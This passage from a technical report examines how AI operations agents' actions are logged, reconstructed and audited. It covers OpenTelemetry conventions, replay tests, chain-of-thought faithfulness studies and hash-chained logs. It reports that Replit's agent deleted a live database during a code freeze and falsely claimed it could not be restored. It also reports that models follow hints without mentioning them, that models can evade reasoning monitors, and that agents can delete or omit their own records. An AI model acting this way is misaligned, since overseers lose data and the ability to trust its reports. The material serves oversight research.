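It is unclear how often real agents keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings are only indirect evidence because they concern security flaws, not gaps in record-keeping. Nian and colleagues' review of earlier research is more relevant, and found that none of the work covered all five dimensions. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were neglected most often.

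### International guidance on what to log

A consensus report that grew out of an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 gives more weight to an agent's reasoning. Its contributors want developers to log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, as well as inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes.

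Software can store most of these, but for the influence of information on a decision, the harness can record only what was in the model's context and what the model wrote about it. The guidance doesn't specify fields or a format, so two companies could both follow it and keep records that can be used to answer different questions.

It makes developers responsible for building the logging and giving users a way to inspect it. The companies that deploy an agent configure the logging for their circumstances and set up alerts based on it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent. This matters for New Relic's connection to AWS's agent, for example, because the two companies' agents exchange data during one investigation and each company may hold only its own part of the record.

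The guidance treats identity as a separate principle. An agent's credentials should be narrow in scope, expire after a set time and be impossible for the agent to pass on. They should also show on whose behalf the agent is acting. Organisations still have to decide how to handle an agent that keeps running after the session of the person who authorised it has ended. For example, an on-call engineer might start an investigation at the end of a shift, and the agent might propose a repair an hour later, when the engineer has gone home. The record should show whether the first engineer's permission still applied or the next engineer renewed it.

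The contributors also describe an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can check afterwards without approving every step. A ledger avoids the delay of approvals, but it only helps people find a mistake after the agent has made it. That may be acceptable for a configuration change that takes a minute to reverse, but not for deleting data.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

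Tools from different companies can share action records more easily if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for telemetry, publishes a set of these names, called "semantic conventions", for use in spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and the spans from one investigation form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Both pages predate the project's move of the conventions to a new location. The main fields are as follows.

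| Content of the field | Requirement level |
| --- | --- |
| Type of operation | Required |
| Agent's ID, name and version; conversation ID; model requested | Required if available or applicable |
| Model that responded, temperature, token counts | Recommended |
| Tool name and ID of the call | Recommended |
| Tool call's arguments and result | Opt-in |
| Instructions, messages to and from the model, definitions of its tools | Opt-in |

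Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software shouldn't capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this content is often large and sensitive. A company may also need to give fewer people access to it than to its other telemetry.

A default trace of the invented incident would therefore show the agent, the model, and which tools were called, in what order and when. It wouldn't show which change the agent undid, what the change history returned or what the diagnosis was. The token counts would give a rough idea of how long the list of changes was, but not what was on it. Such a trace is useful for finding out why an investigation was slow or expensive, which is what much telemetry is for, but it isn't enough to reconstruct the agent's action.

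A team that turns on content capture still has several things to check.

- **Shortened content.** The conventions let software filter or shorten messages before storing them. If the logging software cut the 20 changes in step 4 to ten, an investigator might conclude that the agent had not seen changes that it had. The record needs to show where the logging software removed text.
- **Failed calls.** The field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, and a failed call has a short error type instead. The HolmesGPT agent that declared a healthy checkout service unresponsive had misread the failure of one of its own commands. To understand that mistake, an investigator would need the full error as the model received it, which would be in the captured messages.
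- **Sampling.** Monitoring systems often keep only some traces to save money. The conventions provide for a separate upload of content that should run whether or not the system keeps the trace. For an agent that can change a live system, the team should keep every trace that includes a change.

For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span, which allows separate access controls. OpenTelemetry's page still has a "TODO" in place of a common format for those references, so each supplier may write them differently.

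Storage need not be a serious obstacle. Runs on *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps and 4 million tokens. At about four characters per token, storing the full input and output of every call would take 16 megabytes per run. This total usually includes many repeated messages, because a harness usually sends the earlier messages again at every step. If it resends all of them and each step adds the same amount, each message is counted 34.5 times on average. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each call, would take about 0.5 megabytes per run. Even a platform with 60,000 runs a day would then store about 28 gigabytes a day instead of nearly a terabyte.

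The conventions' fields for model and tool calls don't cover rejected hypotheses, stated confidence, policy checks or approvals, all of which the invented record needed. A team can add its own fields, but other companies' software may not recognize them.

#### Status of the conventions

Both sets of conventions have the status "Development", which means that fields may still change. *Moved*, a notice in OpenTelemetry's documentation, directs readers to a separate repository for the current version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found that the new repository still had Development status and no official release on 21 August. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes traffic between applications and AI models.

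According to Wang, the newer version is more useful for reconstructing an action, although content capture is still opt-in. It has an operation for planning and a standard event for storing an evaluator's score and explanation, which a team could use to attach an engineer's later judgement of whether a diagnosis was right.

Wang also warns that a trace contains only what the software producing it can observe. A gateway like TrueFoundry's can record the model calls that pass through it, but not a search that the agent runs on its own machine. If the change history query in the invented incident had bypassed the gateway, the gateway's trace would have had no span for it. The list of changes would have appeared only in the next message to the model, and only if the team had turned on content capture. Wang advises teams to treat the fields they produce as a versioned interface and to test that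 interface. For an action record, this includes storing the version of the conventions, so that someone reading the record years later knows what each field meant.

### What Google and Datadog keep

Google's published requirements come closer to covering all four questions. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent must log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. Google stores every execution trace from AI Operator in Spanner, its own database. The Actuation Agent, which carries out repairs, tracks each one separately and keeps checking whether it succeeded, so the evidence about a repair doesn't come only from the agent that proposed it.

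Google also uses these traces to improve the agent. A language model compares each run with what an expert would have done. In one example, AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident, and the judging model critiqued its logic and filed a bug report with a plan for a fix. The quality of the critique depends on the trace. If the trace of the invented incident had left out the result of step 4, a judging model might well have approved of the diagnosis.

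Reconstructing what people did is often harder than reconstructing what an agent did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the evidence of an engineer's response is scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, and that assembling it by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. Google built an AI system to assemble this evidence. An agent's queries and the replies it receives already pass through software that can store them, so a well-designed agent could leave a more complete record of what it saw than the engineer it replaces.

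Datadog shows customers a similar account of its agent's investigations. In *Meet the new Bits Investigation*, Green, Tai and Bujnowski describe an Agent Trace view that lists each step, including the tools the agent called, the data it queried and its intermediate analysis. A diagram beside it shows the hypotheses. They suggest that customers use both to check how the agent formed and eliminated hypotheses, and to find out why a result was unexpected.

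| | Google | Datadog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information used | Signals the agent used | Tools called and data queried |
| Alternatives | Hypotheses considered | Tree of hypotheses |
| Confidence | Logged | Not mentioned |
| Authority | Separate agent identity for every action | Not mentioned |
| Repairs | The Actuation Agent tracks them | Customers' automated workflows can carry them out |
| Storage | Every AI Operator trace | Not mentioned |

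The table compares Google's internal rules with a product announcement, so a blank for Datadog doesn't mean its software lacks the feature. The row on repairs could matter most to a customer. Green and colleagues explain that an automated workflow can start an investigation, retrieve the findings and then roll back a change. The investigation's trace would contain the reasons for that rollback, and the workflow's history would contain the rollback itself. To connect them, the workflow needs to store the investigation's ID with the action.

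Neither company's account specifies whether the company keeps query results exactly as the model received them or a separate copy of the data the tool returned. For the invented incident, "signals used" could mean the full list of 20 changes or just a line naming C-118.

### Why replay is not reconstruction

A team with an incomplete record may use replay, which means running the agent again and watching what it does. Replay can show what the agent tends to do in a situation, but it doesn't establish what the agent did on a particular occasion, as reconstruction does.

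A model can produce different outputs from the same inputs because it usually chooses each token partly at random. Reusing the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices, doesn't guarantee the same output. OpenTelemetry describes it as only making the same result "more likely". Bi and colleagues saw agents get the same case right in one run and wrong in another, though less often with a stronger model.

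A replay that gives another answer therefore doesn't show that the record is wrong. If the agent had a 70% chance of naming C-118 from the information it had, about three replays in ten would name something else. A replay that gives the same answer doesn't prove that the record is right either, because the agent may reach the same diagnosis in a different way. For example, it could still name C-118 if it saw both changes.

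The provider may also have withdrawn the original model, in which case the team can only replay the incident with a different one. A general model name may refer to a newer version by then, which is why the conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded.

The telemetry may also be gone, because monitoring systems commonly delete detailed data after a while or reduce it to averages. A query for the state of the payments service at 14:07 might return an hourly average that hides the slowdown. The service now has 50 connections again, so an agent that investigated it would find nothing wrong.

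Replaying an agent with stored results instead of live tools solves some of these problems and prevents the agent from undoing a change on the real system. But the agent may make a query that it didn't make the first time, and the record will have no result for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids this by storing results for queries that a particular agent may never make. To do the same, a company would have to save all those results during a live incident, before knowing which ones a future replay might need.

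It is easier to replay a single step. The team gives the model exactly the messages it had before step 5 and asks for a diagnosis 20 times, then repeats this with only D-42 added to the list of changes. Suppose the model names C-118 alone in 19 of 20 runs with the original list, but in only 7 of 20 with D-42 added. This would be good evidence that the missing entry affected the diagnosis, provided that the model and its settings are the same as before. It would not prove what the agent would have done at 14:11 if D-42 had been listed, because the model still named C-118 alone in some of the runs that included it.

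The test depends on the result of step 4, the field whose loss did the most damage earlier. A team that hadn't stored it couldn't reproduce the messages before step 5 and might unknowingly test the model with a complete list.

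## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain what it did

The record of the invented incident shows what the agent had read when it named C-118. To find out why it chose C-118, an investigator would probably start with the agent's own account. That account is one of three things that people call an explanation:

- The **causal history** is whatever in fact produced the output, including the inputs, the model's computation and any random choice of tokens.
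- The **justification** is the evidence that the diagnosis is right.
- The **stated reasons** are what the agent wrote, before or after acting, about why it acted.

An investigator can have any one of these without the other two. Here are three invented variations on the incident.

| What the investigator has | How this could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Causal history only | Tests show that the model tends to blame the last change on any list, and C-118 was last. Its place on the list is no evidence against it, and the agent never mentioned it. |
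| Justification only | An engineer later runs the old checkout code on 5 connections, and the shop slows down. This is good evidence that C-118 was enough to cause the slowdown, but the agent didn't have it. |
| Stated reasons only | The agent writes that the payments service's logs showed timeouts. It never read those logs. |

Real agents can also give correct diagnoses without the evidence to support them. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tested seven models on faults in data pipelines and found that 75 of 431 correct diagnoses covered less than half of the expected evidence. All 75 came from cases with an explicit error, which suggests that the error's wording sometimes revealed the answer.

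### The argument for logging a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is tempting to treat a log of this text as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against doing so, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. The argument for logging has three premises:

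1. The log contains all the reasoning that the model wrote.
2. That reasoning influenced the action.
3. The reasoning left out nothing that decided the action.

If all three are true, the log explains the action. But a log can be missing a decisive passage. Even a complete log can contain reasoning the model didn't need to reach its choice, and reasoning that did shape the choice can leave out another influence, such as C-118's place on the list.

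### What operators can record

How much reasoning a team can log depends on who runs the model. A team that runs an open-weight model itself can log everything the model writes. DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model also returns its reasoning, in a separate field from the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally return only a summary of the reasoning for their newer models. A company that builds a product on one of these models can withhold the summary from its customers.

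The first premise therefore fails for many of the strongest models. An operator can't compare the summary with the original reasoning, so they can't tell whether a detail missing from the summary was also missing from the reasoning. The action record should at least label the text as a summary.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes anything. The experts worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, under adversarial conditions, models like Astra could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning.

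### Whether the reasoning influenced the action

Researchers can test the second premise by altering the model's written reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced a model's reasoning with three dots and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the text.

They ran this test on three small open models, using only cases where a model had followed a planted hint without mentioning it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B and mostly under 20% for the other two models. So in most of these cases, the reasoning made no difference to the answer. Because the test included only cases where the model hadn't mentioned the hint, the results don't show how often this happens in general.

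A model can also state a rule in its reasoning and then not follow it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write four labelled lines before each action: the chance of winning, the chance needed to justify a bet, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but it decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

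Such departures from a stated rule made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, compared with 8% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Of Haiku's departures, 99.5% were on the cautious side. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved their rate, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

In the example, Haiku wrote down why it departed from the rule, so only someone who read the rule without the rest of the text would have been misled. An operations agent might similarly write "rule out later changes before undoing one" and then undo a change without ruling anything out.

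### Whether the reasoning left out something decisive

The usual test of the third premise is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, used this design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
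4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

That share is the faithfulness rate. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites the paper's rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young also notes that the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a long account isn't necessarily complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and a Claude model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied greatly with the type of hint. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

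| Hint | Share acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% |

Operations agents regularly encounter influences similar to the hints that the models acknowledged least often. For example, the ticket from last month's slowdown may contain the agent's earlier diagnosis, or a senior engineer may have posted a guess in the chat. The agent could follow either without mentioning it.

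A helpful influence may be even less likely to appear in the reasoning. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

#### How far to trust the rates

How often models acknowledge hints depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young suggests three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the new judge defined acknowledgement more broadly.

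On the same answers, a second method that combined keyword matching with three other judging models gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. A supplier's claim that its model is "90% faithful" would therefore mean little unless the supplier also named the hints and the judging method. Still, by the ratings of Young's main judge, every model left some hints unacknowledged, including about one in ten for the best model.

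By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although short answers also omit many things for lack of space. Either way, a team that stores only the ticket loses most of these mentions.

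#### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A model's computation happens in many parts at once, and any written account has to leave some of it out. They support this with a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. If n attempts at a question followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, then

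faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9. They interpret this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. For hints in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

Faithful@k would rise with more attempts even if every attempt had the same small chance of mentioning the hint. With a 13% chance per attempt, it would reach 0.89 after 16 attempts. An investigator has the reasoning from a single run, so the 13% figure is more relevant. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning matters when judging a model, but an account that omits a decisive factor fails the third premise either way. The paper's published version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), makes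 the modest and easily accepted claim that missing hint words alone don't prove that reasoning is unfaithful.

### Reasoning on hard tasks is more informative

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but some tasks are too hard to do without using written reasoning as working memory. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether the reasoning is more revealing on those tasks. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions that they couldn't solve without help, each with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

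METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how well each model could interpret them without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors.

This is a looser standard than the one in the hint tests. If a clue reads "7 + 8 × 2", a model that works out 16 and then 23 passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers, because its account still shows how it got from them to the answer. METR also used special instructions to make the models use the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they had.

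*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often, and the increase was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. If Dhoot had only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, some of the model's apparent concealment could be due to the summary omitting mentions of the hint.

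Dhoot measured how much a model needs its written reasoning as

need = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when forced to answer at once.

This depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. As models improve, they may be able to do more of an investigation without writing it down. Models in the study usually showed their working even when they didn't need it, but Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against monitors.

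An operations agent's written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to its long calculations than to its simple preferences. The Kiro agent couldn't easily have matched thousands of stream errors to routing records without leaving tool calls or text behind. But an agent can favor the last change on a list without writing anything down, so reasoning that doesn't mention this preference is only weak evidence that the agent didn't have it.

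### Checking an account against the record

An agent's account is easier to trust if an engineer can check it against something the model didn't write. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of an agent must cover its sequence of actions and tool calls as well as its final text. The action record contains those calls, so an engineer can look for the query and result behind each claim. Suppose the agent in the invented incident had given these four reasons on the ticket.

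| Claim | Recorded step | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number of customer requests was normal | 2 | The result supports it |
| Payments had run out of connections | 3 | The result supports it |
| C-118 was the latest change | 4 | It matches the list that the agent received, but it is false |
| The payments logs showed timeouts | None | The agent never read those logs |

The check exposes the invented log evidence immediately. The claim about the latest change passes, because D-42 was missing from the list. A link to a result shows that the agent had a source for its claim, but the source can still be incomplete. The link also doesn't show whether the claim affected the diagnosis.

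Software can compare an agent's stated decision with its action if the agent writes the decision in a fixed field. When Wang used a program to find Haiku's decision in free text, the decision appeared to contradict the action 26.4% of the time. With a labelled decision line, the figure fell to 0.7%. Most of the apparent contradictions came from sentences that mentioned several options before choosing one. An operations team that scans its agent's prose for contradictions could get many false alarms for the same reason.

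#### The Replit database deletion

A case from July 2025 shows why an agent's account of events needs checking. During a code freeze, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live company database that the investor Jason Lemkin was using. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database with a rollback. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that it had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

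Tom's Hardware quotes the explanation the agent gave when Lemkin pressed it, which included the word "panicked". Someone with access to the backups could have tested the agent's earlier claim that no version survived, but no log entry could confirm the panic. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the word describes what led the model to issue its commands. The model had learned from text written by people, who might use the same word after such a mistake.

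Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. They show that the agent was wrong about the rollback, but not why it deleted the data. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature reverses database changes. The feature also reverses the AI's conversation context, so anyone who uses it after an incident should first save the conversation.

### Removing evidence and running the agent again

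A team can test whether a piece of evidence affected a diagnosis by removing or altering it and running the agent again. Kwok and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 55 data pipeline tasks. Whenever a tool call first revealed an item on the expected path of evidence, their software replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. The agent could then continue freely.

Only two of the 17 correct and well-supported diagnoses changed. None of the three that were correct but lacked enough evidence changed. This fits the idea that well-supported diagnoses depend more on the evidence, but the numbers are tiny. Kwok and colleagues also didn't repeat the runs with nothing hidden, so ordinary variation between runs could account for both changes. They conclude that their evidence score shows what an agent inspected but doesn't establish that the diagnosis depended on it.

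*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that because models' outputs vary, tests of faithfulness shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. A team should therefore run each test several times. The paper also cites research in which asking for an explanation made a model's answers worse, so the team should keep the original instructions and change only the evidence.

The team can again replay step 5 of the invented incident from the stored messages, removing or altering evidence instead of adding D-42. These results, from 20 runs of each version, are also invented.

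| Messages sent to the model | Runs naming C-118 |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 19 of 20 |
| Without the connection metrics from step 3 | 18 of 20 |
| Without those metrics, and with C-118 described only as "configuration change" | 6 of 20 |
| Complete, but with the list of changes in reverse order | 11 of 20 |

The diagnosis hardly changed when the team removed the connection metrics, but the list of changes still mentioned the cut from 50 connections to 5. When the team removed both, the model usually named something else. Information about connections therefore did matter, and either source was enough for the model to reach its diagnosis. If the team had removed only the metrics, it might have concluded that the shortage of connections, which the agent gave as a reason, played no part.

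An unchanged diagnosis can therefore mean that the agent had the same information from elsewhere, or that it never used it. If the agent had still named C-118 in 19 of 20 runs with both sources removed, the team would have good grounds to doubt the stated reason. The agent might have been naming the most recent change it could see.

Reversing the list changes none of the facts but moves C-118 from last to first. The drop from 19 runs to 11 is larger than chance would usually produce, so the order of the list affects this model's diagnosis. The agent's account didn't mention the order, so nobody would learn about this effect from the written reasoning.

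A changed diagnosis shows that the altered evidence affects what the model tends to conclude. As with any replay, it doesn't show what happened in the original run. The alteration can also introduce a new influence. For instance, a notice that access is restricted could lead an agent to suspect a permissions fault. Twenty runs per version are enough to detect large effects but not to distinguish a small effect from none.

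A team also can't use the results to work out which evidence matters on a different system. *EviRCA* (2026) reports that without traces, a diagnostic agent's share of correct diagnoses fell by 45.1 percentage points on a telecoms system but only 3.7 on a bank's. A team that had tested only on the bank's system could wrongly decide that its agent didn't need traces.

### Evidence from inside the model

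Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. One method, the logit lens, shows which words the activations in a middle layer make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to reasoning that never mentioned the professor hint, looking for points where a word from the hint, such as "Stanford", was among the five most likely in some layer. This can reveal traces of a hint that don't appear in the text.

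A word's presence in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer. To test whether it did, the study used causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. The study found that a hint could act partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. In such cases, the reasoning helped cause the answer but didn't fully explain it.

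Similar methods could in principle test whether the model's choice of C-118 depended on its place on the list. However, the logit lens works best when researchers know what to look for. Zaman and Srivastava knew the hint's wording because they had planted it, but an investigator usually does not know which influences to look for. The experiments also used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions, whereas an operations agent carries out long investigations.

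Most operators can't use these methods because their model provider's service returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. The provider could run the analysis on its own model. A team that runs an open-weight model has access to the activations, but few operations teams have the research skills to analyze them. Altering the evidence and rerunning the agent requires only the stored messages and the same version of the model.

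## Protecting the record and the legal duty to keep it

An investigator who replays step 5 of the invented incident assumes that the stored messages are the ones the model received. But someone may have changed them since, or the software may never have stored some of them. Investigators rely on four properties of an action record, and each can fail separately.

| Property | Meaning | A failure in the invented incident |
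| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Every event that belongs in the record is there | The agent also undoes another change, and no entry mentions it |
| Integrity | Every entry is as its writer left it | An engineer later adds D-42 to the list in step 4, so the agent seems to have ignored it |
| Authenticity | Every entry comes from the writer it names | A person logs in as ops-agent-3 and undoes a change, and the record attributes it to the agent |
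| Availability | Investigators can retrieve and read the record when they need it | A clean-up job deletes the result of step 4 before anyone investigates |

A record with all four properties can still contain a false entry, because the writer may have made a mistake or lied.

### Why the agent shouldn't keep its own record

An agent's record usually comes from its harness, which can leave things out by accident. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Numbering the steps wouldn't have revealed the gaps, because the harness would not have numbered the missing exchanges.

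An operations agent also has unusual power over the systems that store records. An agent freeing space on a full disk might delete old logs, including its own. An attacker who took control of the agent could use its credentials to hide what it had done. The agent's account should therefore be able to add entries at most, and a separate account should control storage and deletion.

This stops the agent from editing its record but not from omitting something. To detect omissions, a team needs a second record, written by something the agent doesn't control. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then built a separate ledger, one part of which logs all traffic between the harness and the model, while another logs the processes that the harness starts and the files it changes. A program compares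 the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was fabricated or altered.

Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules in advance and tested them on three coding agents. The program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. But the rules need tuning for each harness. In an earlier test on five agents, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand.

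Careful reading is a poor substitute for protecting the record. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Operations teams may already have a second record of repairs. A separate program writes the online shop's change history, and it could list every undo with the account that made it. If an undo appears only in the change history, the action record is incomplete, and if it appears only in the action record, the undo failed or never happened. Queries are harder to check because they change nothing. The team would need the queried systems, or a gateway that the agent can't bypass, to log the replies.

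The same comparison can test general claims about an agent, but refuting one is easier than supporting it, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose the team claims that the agent undid only C-118 that day. If the change history lists another undo by the agent, the claim is false. To support the claim, the team has to find no other undo and also show that the history would have listed one if it had happened.

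A system independent of the agent should also record approvals. In a case Zhao constructed, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment through an authorization server, a program that issues permissions. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed one such email in the agent's own chat window, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, regardless of what the person who clicked intended. For an L2 repair, the approval system should likewise record the exact change approved and who approved it.

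### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers its content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Here is part of the invented record as a chain, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Step | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
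| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20 changes, ending with C-118 | 7c1e | 93ab |
| 5 | Diagnosis: C-118, confidence 0.9 | 93ab | e20f |
| 6 | Policy check: allowed by R-7 | e20f | 51d4 |

If an engineer adds D-42 to step 4, that step's hash changes, say to b876, while step 5 still contains the old hash, 93ab. A program that checks the chain will find the mismatch. The engineer could correct step 5, but that changes step 5's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in step 6. To hide the edit, the engineer has to recalculate every hash up to step 8, the last entry.

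Anyone who can write to the whole log can recalculate the hashes in a fraction of a second. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. If the team had sent the hash of step 8 to an outside party at 14:15, the rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one that party holds.

An outside copy also shows when entries have been removed from the end of the log. Without steps 7 and 8, steps 1 to 6 still form a valid chain, and the record looks as if the agent had permission to undo C-118 but never did. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents in biology that detects such gaps by checking the log against a final hash and an entry count from an independent source.

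| Change to the record | Chain alone | Chain with its latest hash held outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits or deletes an earlier entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Someone cuts off the end | Not exposed | Exposed |
| The software never logs an event | Not exposed | Not exposed |
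| The software writes a false entry | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The outside copy protects only the entries made before it. Even a perfect copy does not help with the last two rows, because the chain preserves whatever the software wrote. Dai and colleagues confirmed this with Aider, another coding agent, after adding a hash chain to its record. They made Aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but the separate ledger revealed the omission or invention every time.

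A digital signature adds evidence of authenticity, because only someone with the writer's secret key can produce it. But if the harness holds the key, a faulty or compromised harness can sign false entries.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with publication on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. For each action, the recorder stores what the agent proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent.

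The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues consider unstable across models and potentially sensitive. It also has no field for stated confidence or rejected hypotheses, so an operations team would have to add both.

The recorder protects events in three steps:

1. It links them in a hash chain.
2. It groups them, typically 100 at a time, into a Merkle tree. This means hashing the events' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. An auditor can then confirm that an event belongs to the batch with about seven other hashes and without seeing the other 99 events.
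3. It combines the batch's final hash, Mₜ, with the result for the previous batch, Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), and publishes Rₜ on the blockchain. Rₜ is 32 bytes long and contains none of the events' content.

Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how many attacks each version detected.

| Attack | Chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
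| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

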